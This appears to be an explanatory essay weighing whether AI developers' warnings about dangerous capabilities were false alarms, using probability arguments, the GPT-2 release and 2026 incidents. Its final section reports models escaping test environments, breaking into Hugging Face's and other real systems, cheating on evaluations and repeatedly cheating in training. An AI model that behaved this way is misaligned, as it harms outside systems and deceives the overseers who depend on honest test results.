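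A year without an attack is weak evidence about whether Larch could help with one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it could. If it could, the chance of an attack in the next year is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them. If it couldn't, there will be no attack. A year without an attack then lowers the 20% to 19.8% if the safeguards were on and to 18.4% if they were off. Such a year therefore gives little support to critics who call the warning a false alarm or to a developer that credits its safeguards.

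Researchers can learn more by testing the ability again with better methods, as they partly did for the warnings of 2025 in the laboratory trial with novices. They can also look at what happened when someone released a similar model without the precaution. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2, about as large as the version OpenAI was still holding back. No wave of misuse followed, which suggests that the danger was small. Waiting may still have been reasonable in February, when OpenAI knew less and a delay did fairly little harm.

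The wording of a warning also affects whether it can be false. Suppose a developer correctly thinks that each of ten models has a 20% chance of being over a threshold, and two turn out to be over. If it labelled all ten "over", it was wrong eight times, a slightly worse record than that of tornado warnings. If it published the 20% figure, its estimate matched the results. "We cannot rule it out" would also have been accurate, but it is such a weak claim that the developer would earn little credit for being right.

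### Models that broke into real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Other developers' models also escaped from tests, including the Anthropic models that had hacked real websites.

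These incidents count strongly against the claim that the warnings were empty. More than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Jones listed loss of control among the fears that had not come true. The incidents also make the warnings about hacking ability more credible, because the models got into systems that were not built for the test.

The break-ins don't confirm all the other warnings. The known damage was far smaller than the catastrophes company leaders have described, and CSIS points out that biological weapons still require materials and laboratory work that a model can't supply. A reader could reasonably give more weight to the developers' warnings about hacking but not to those about biology. The reader might also trust the developers' honesty more but their competence less, since the break-ins happened during tests the developers were running.

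OpenAI had its own earlier warning. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models caused an outage weeks before the break-in, and the company then found that they had been cheating in training. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the cheating returned within days.
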